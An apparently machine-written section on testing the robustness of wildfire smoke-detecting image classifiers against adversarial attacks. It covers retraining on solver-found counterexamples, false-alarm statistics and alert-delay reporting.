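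### Retraining on counterexamples

Formal verification can supply training examples as well as proofs. When the solver finds a fire that the airborne classifier misses, the *veriFIRE* team looks for the background texture or fire pattern responsible, adds similar examples to the training data, and retrains the model. This resembles adversarial training, except that the solver searches only changes that a real fire or sensor could produce.

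Counterexamples also take little compute to find. The 212 in the blur tests took about 2.6 hours of GPU time in total. But the team reports no results from before and after retraining, so the size of any gain is unknown. To measure it, the team could rerun the queries on backgrounds not used for retraining and check that false alarms hadn't increased.

### What a sound test would report

Researchers testing robustness should state epsilon and the pixel scale, and compare epsilon with the contrast of the plumes. They should also test random noise of the same size for comparison, and try several attacks, including at least one not used in training.

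A defence needs to be tested against attacks designed to defeat it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) evaluated 11 defences and found that such attacks could substantially bypass them. A test of a fire camera should therefore attack the whole system, including its filters and any comparison between frames.

Tests should report missed detections and false alarms separately, at the threshold the operator uses. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) does this for person detection, counting an attack as successful if the person escapes detection at the model's usual threshold. Lébé and colleagues likewise test attacks that hide objects separately from attacks that create false detections.

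Measuring false alarms requires many smoke-free scenes. If a detector raises no false alarms in N independent frames, we can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such frames without a false alarm. ALERTCalifornia collects three million frames in less than half a day, but successive frames from one camera are far from independent, so the test should cover many cameras, seasons and kinds of weather.

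Finally, the test should report the delay between the first visible smoke and the first alert, with and without the attack. Suppose a camera scans the same area every two minutes, and an attack raises its miss rate from 30% to 60% per pass. If the misses are independent, the average delay grows by only about two minutes. If the attack hides the same plumes on every pass, the system never reports them. The test should count those fires as undetected, because averaging the delay over only the detected fires would make the attack look harmless.
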